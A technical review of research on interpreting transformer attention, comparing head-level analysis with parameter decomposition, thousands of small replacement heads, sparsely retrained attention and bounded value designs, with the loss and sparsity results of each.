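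The statistical evidence is stronger. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a network with 100,000 features to imitate an attention layer of an 18-layer model. Each feature moved information between positions using its own fixed mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. When each feature could use only one head, the network usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. The single-head features also linked seemingly unrelated tokens more often.

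This result suggests that many behaviours involve several heads, but it could arise without any hidden structure. For example, if a layer has two similar induction heads, a feature for induction will do better with both, even though either head alone is easy to understand.

Behaviours may also be spread across layers. Jermyn and colleagues trained one sparse autoencoder on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 together. It needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders with the same error. They chose these layers for having the clearest induction heads, so two randomly chosen layers might have less in common.

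### Splitting the weights into rank-one pieces

Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, has developed a method that doesn't start from heads at all. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* calls it adversarial parameter decomposition. It works as follows:

1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces and a small remainder, W = Σ u vᵀ + Δ. Each piece measures how far its input lies along one direction v and writes along one direction u in proportion. A matrix can have more pieces than rows.

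2. Train a separate network to estimate how important each piece is at each position in a text, on a scale from 0 to 1. An importance of 0 means that the model's output there shouldn't depend on the piece.

3. Multiply each piece by a factor between its importance and 1. A piece with importance 1 stays whole, while a piece with importance 0 can take any strength from nothing to full.

4. Run the model with these altered weights and measure the KL divergence from its original predictions. Choose the factors at random in some runs, and in others search for the factors that do the most damage.

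5. Adjust the pieces and the importance estimates to keep the damage small while making as few pieces as possible important at each position. Further penalties discourage pieces that are important on many inputs and keep the remainder small.

The two heads in the "keep" example show why the search for damage matters. On "stay … in", one adds 3 to the logit of "mind" and the other subtracts 3. A test that removed every supposedly unimportant part at once would classify both heads as unimportant, because removing both changes nothing, even though removing only one changes the logit by 3. With a random factor between 0 and 1 on each head, the average size of the change is 1, and a search would quickly find the combination that gives 3. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) applied an earlier version of the method, which used only random factors, to toy models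 with known mechanisms.

The newer study decomposed a language model with 67 million parameters, four layers and six heads per layer. It split 24 weight matrices into 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 were in use. On average, 205 pieces mattered at any one position.

| Version of the model | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 |
| All pieces at full strength, without the remainder | 2.72 |
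| Less important pieces weakened at random | 2.84 |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 |

The pieces therefore add up to almost the original model, but the few that supposedly matter at each position don't fully reproduce it. The original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training compute.

The decomposition also withstands only a limited search for ways to damage its predictions. After 20 search steps, the divergence from the original predictions was 0.83, well above the 0.22 produced by changing a prediction from 50–50 to 80–20. After 160 steps, it was 25.3. The paper acknowledges this weakness but argues that complete robustness might not be desirable.

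### One pair of pieces in most heads of a layer

A piece can extend over several heads because the model stacks the query matrices of a layer's six heads into one large matrix, and does the same with the keys. A query piece reads one direction of the residual stream and writes a different section of its output to each head. In any one head, the attention score is then a sum over pairs of pieces:

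score = Σ (v_q · xᵢ) (u_qᵀ R u_k) (v_k · xⱼ)

Here u_q and u_k are that head's sections, and R is a rotation that depends on the distance between the two positions. The formula resembles the breakdown into pairs of autoencoder features, but its terms come from the weights.

The study looked mainly at layer 1, the second of the four layers. That layer has 15 query pieces and 48 key pieces in use, and none lies entirely within one head. This is only weak evidence that heads share computation, because a piece could have weights in a head without affecting it much.

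The largest query piece and the largest key piece give better evidence. The query piece is important at 96.7% of positions and the key piece at 99.8%. Their combined contribution to the attention score is strongest at short distances and becomes weak or negative further back. This pattern appears in L1H1, which the usual test identifies as the layer's previous-token head, and to some extent in most other heads. Ablating the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. Ablating any other query piece made no visible difference.

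L1H1 puts only about 60% of its attention on the previous token, and other heads use the same mechanism to attend to recent tokens, so calling L1H1 a previous-token head would leave out much of what the layer does. The heads don't seem redundant, though, because their value matrices mostly read different parts of the source vector. Together they may carry more information from recent tokens than one head could. The paper treats this evidence as weak.

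The penalty on important pieces may favour this kind of sharing. If several heads respond to the same direction at nearly every position, a shared piece counts once instead of once per head. The ablation confirms that the shared piece affects several heads, but heads can also easily share an almost constant preference for nearby tokens. The evidence from two more selective behaviours is mixed.

- Punctuation: the same query piece also pairs with a key piece for punctuation, line breaks and words such as "the" and "and". This raises attention to earlier punctuation in most heads, at different distances. L1H4 attends far back, while L1H0 and L1H5 attend only a few tokens back. The evidence comes from the weights and from example texts, without an ablation.
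- "It is" and "there is": another query piece responds to forms of "to be" and verbs such as "seems". It pairs with a key piece for "it" and with another for "there", "here" and "it". The query piece usually matters in phrases like "there is" but not in "she is", although it sometimes links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. This behaviour is mostly in L1H3, with a smaller part in L1H5 and almost nothing elsewhere.

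For "it is" and "there is", studying L1H3 alone would lose fairly little.

### The case for heads

Any explanation of attention weights has to consider individual heads at some point, because each head has its own softmax. Suppose a pair of pieces gives one source a score of 2 in two heads, and the only other source has a score of 0 in the first head and 6 in the second. The source with the score of 2 then gets 88% of the attention in the first head and 2% in the second. The Goodfire study has to rescale the contributions within each head before it can compare them across heads.

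Heads are also easy to remove and identify. Researchers can take out exactly what L10H7 writes without training anything, and everyone who downloads GPT-2 Small gets the same L10H7. But the pieces come from a training process in which someone has to balance several penalties. They still aren't arbitrary, since the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 when the researchers varied the number available eightfold.

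Some heads also have one dominant role that would be awkward to describe in smaller units. L10H7 follows much the same rule for "love", "Beijing" and thousands of other words. A rank-one piece writes in only one direction, so describing the rule would take many pieces, and someone would have to notice that they belong together. Luger and colleagues raise the same objection to methods that give every unit a single output direction, because those methods split succession and induction into many parts.

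They regard heads as stand-ins for a better unit that nobody has found yet. They expect it to look roughly like a head, perhaps with a different size or a modified softmax. The line-length head in Claude 3.5 Haiku would probably become three such units, while the head that selects answers to multiple-choice questions might remain one. That view fits the evidence better than giving up on heads. A head with a dominant role is worth explaining, as long as the explanation doesn't assume only that head plays the role.

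The Goodfire study used a model about half the size of GPT-2 Small, so it doesn't show that the method works on larger models. Most of its analysis of attention covers one layer, and it doesn't trace how later layers use the information that this layer moves. In some decompositions, the researchers also saw signs that a single piece took part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether its input was positive or negative. This suggests that units smaller than a head can also have more than one function.

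Each piece also belongs to a single weight matrix, so the copy suppression that L10H7 shares with L11H10 would appear as separate pieces in two layers until someone grouped them. The study introduces a grouping method but rarely uses it.

### Replacing a layer with thousands of small heads

Another approach keeps the general form of attention heads but uses many more, smaller ones. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) train a replacement for each attention layer to reproduce the layer's output from the same input. Each small head reads one direction of the source vector and writes one direction to the residual stream. Only the most active small heads contribute at each position.

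| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Small heads per layer | About 6,000 | About 32,000 |
| Small heads active at a position | 64 | 128 |
| Separate query-key circuits per layer | 96 | 256 |
| Parameters in the original layer | 2.25 million | 64 million |
| Parameters in the replacement | 18 million | 512 million |

Some of the small heads have very specific roles. In Llama-3.1-8B, three of them retrieve the first number in "36+62=". One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and a third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. In Pythia-160M, one small head performs induction only for the word "you". In the original model, L5H0 and L5H7 share this work almost equally. Both are ordinary induction heads, and each would make sense by itself even though it does only part of this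 work.

To see how common such sharing is, He and colleagues counted the original heads needed to account for 90% of each small head's output in Pythia-160M. An appendix reports that about half the small heads come mainly from one original head, a quarter from two and the rest from three or more, but the main text says that only about 25% extend over several heads, so the estimate is uncertain.

The method requires extra parameters, and in one test the replacement left about 11% of the variation in the layer's output unexplained. Most of the small heads are inactive, which wastes much of the computation. The method also treats each layer separately, so it can't find a behaviour that spans two layers.

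The small heads aren't fully independent either. Giving each one a simpler query-key circuit made the results much worse, so groups of 64 or 128 share a circuit as large as an original head's. He et al. acknowledge that such a group is almost the same as an ordinary head with a limit on how many of its outputs can be active. Freezing these circuits at the original heads' weights raised the unexplained variation only from 11.2% to 12.4%. The original heads therefore seem to be reasonable units for explaining where attention goes, and smaller units help mostly by separating what the heads write.

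Jermyn and colleagues had tried a similar replacement layer, with penalties that favoured simple heads. They found some heads that performed induction and others that each followed a single rule about pairs of words, but the results were always messy. They blamed training difficulties they couldn't solve, and moved on to narrower experiments.

### Training models for readable attention

Developers can also train a model so that its attention is easier to explain. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, which cut GPT-2 to 0.22% of its attention connections, adds a gate to every connection between two positions. Each gate is open or shut, with a probability that depends on the query and the key. Training closes as many gates as it can while keeping the model's loss close to a chosen target.

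The retrained GPT-2 needs fewer heads for the same task. The researchers gave both versions a string of letters followed by most of the same string, and ranked the heads by their effect on the model's preference for the correct next letter. Accounting for 90% of this preference took 61 of the 144 heads in the original model and nine in the retrained model, which had much cleaner induction patterns. The ranking tested heads one at a time, so a set smaller than 61 might be enough. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* reports that, over several tasks in two models, the retrained versions needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections.

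The larger of the two, OLMo-7B, kept 0.44% of its connections, with a loss target of 2.29 compared with an original loss of 2.25. These increases in loss are small, but the models trained on short passages, of 64 tokens for GPT-2 and 512 for OLMo, so the results may not carry over to long documents, where distant connections matter more. Explaining a retrained model is also different from explaining the original.

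*Legible-by-Construction* (Oskin, 2026) changes what a head's values mean instead of reducing its connections. In an ordinary head, each number in the value vector can be any size and has no obvious meaning. Oskin uses a function to limit each number to between 0 and 1, so that it can indicate how strongly some feature is present at a token. Training then pushes these numbers towards 0 or 1. A second design combines two features at a time. If A is 0.9 and B is 0.2, "A and B" is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and "A and not B" is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

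Oskin trained models with 125 million parameters and counted a value as selective if it varied with the text and was close to 0 or 1 most of the time. In 14 of the 15 settings, between 44% and 62% of the values were selective. In a sample from one middle layer, about half the selective values had a clear meaning, such as one that was high for "body", "mind", "love" and "idea". If the same were true of every layer, roughly a quarter of all the values would have a clear meaning.

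One attempt to make heads readable forced their output to correspond to vocabulary tokens. It failed completely because the heads learned to write a constant that reflected how common each token is, regardless of the text. Oskin's successful designs therefore restrict what a head detects but not what it writes.

When every head used the simpler design, the models were worse at predicting the last word of a passage. Their perplexity was between 146 and 210, depending on the training penalties, compared with 109 for an ordinary model. Scores on two other language tests stayed close to normal. Some mixtures of modified and ordinary heads failed to train. Each result comes from a single training run.

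Oskin's design can help separate the functions of a head that writes several kinds of information. It helps much less with a behaviour spread over several heads, because each readable value still belongs to one head, and the queries and keys are as hard to interpret as before.
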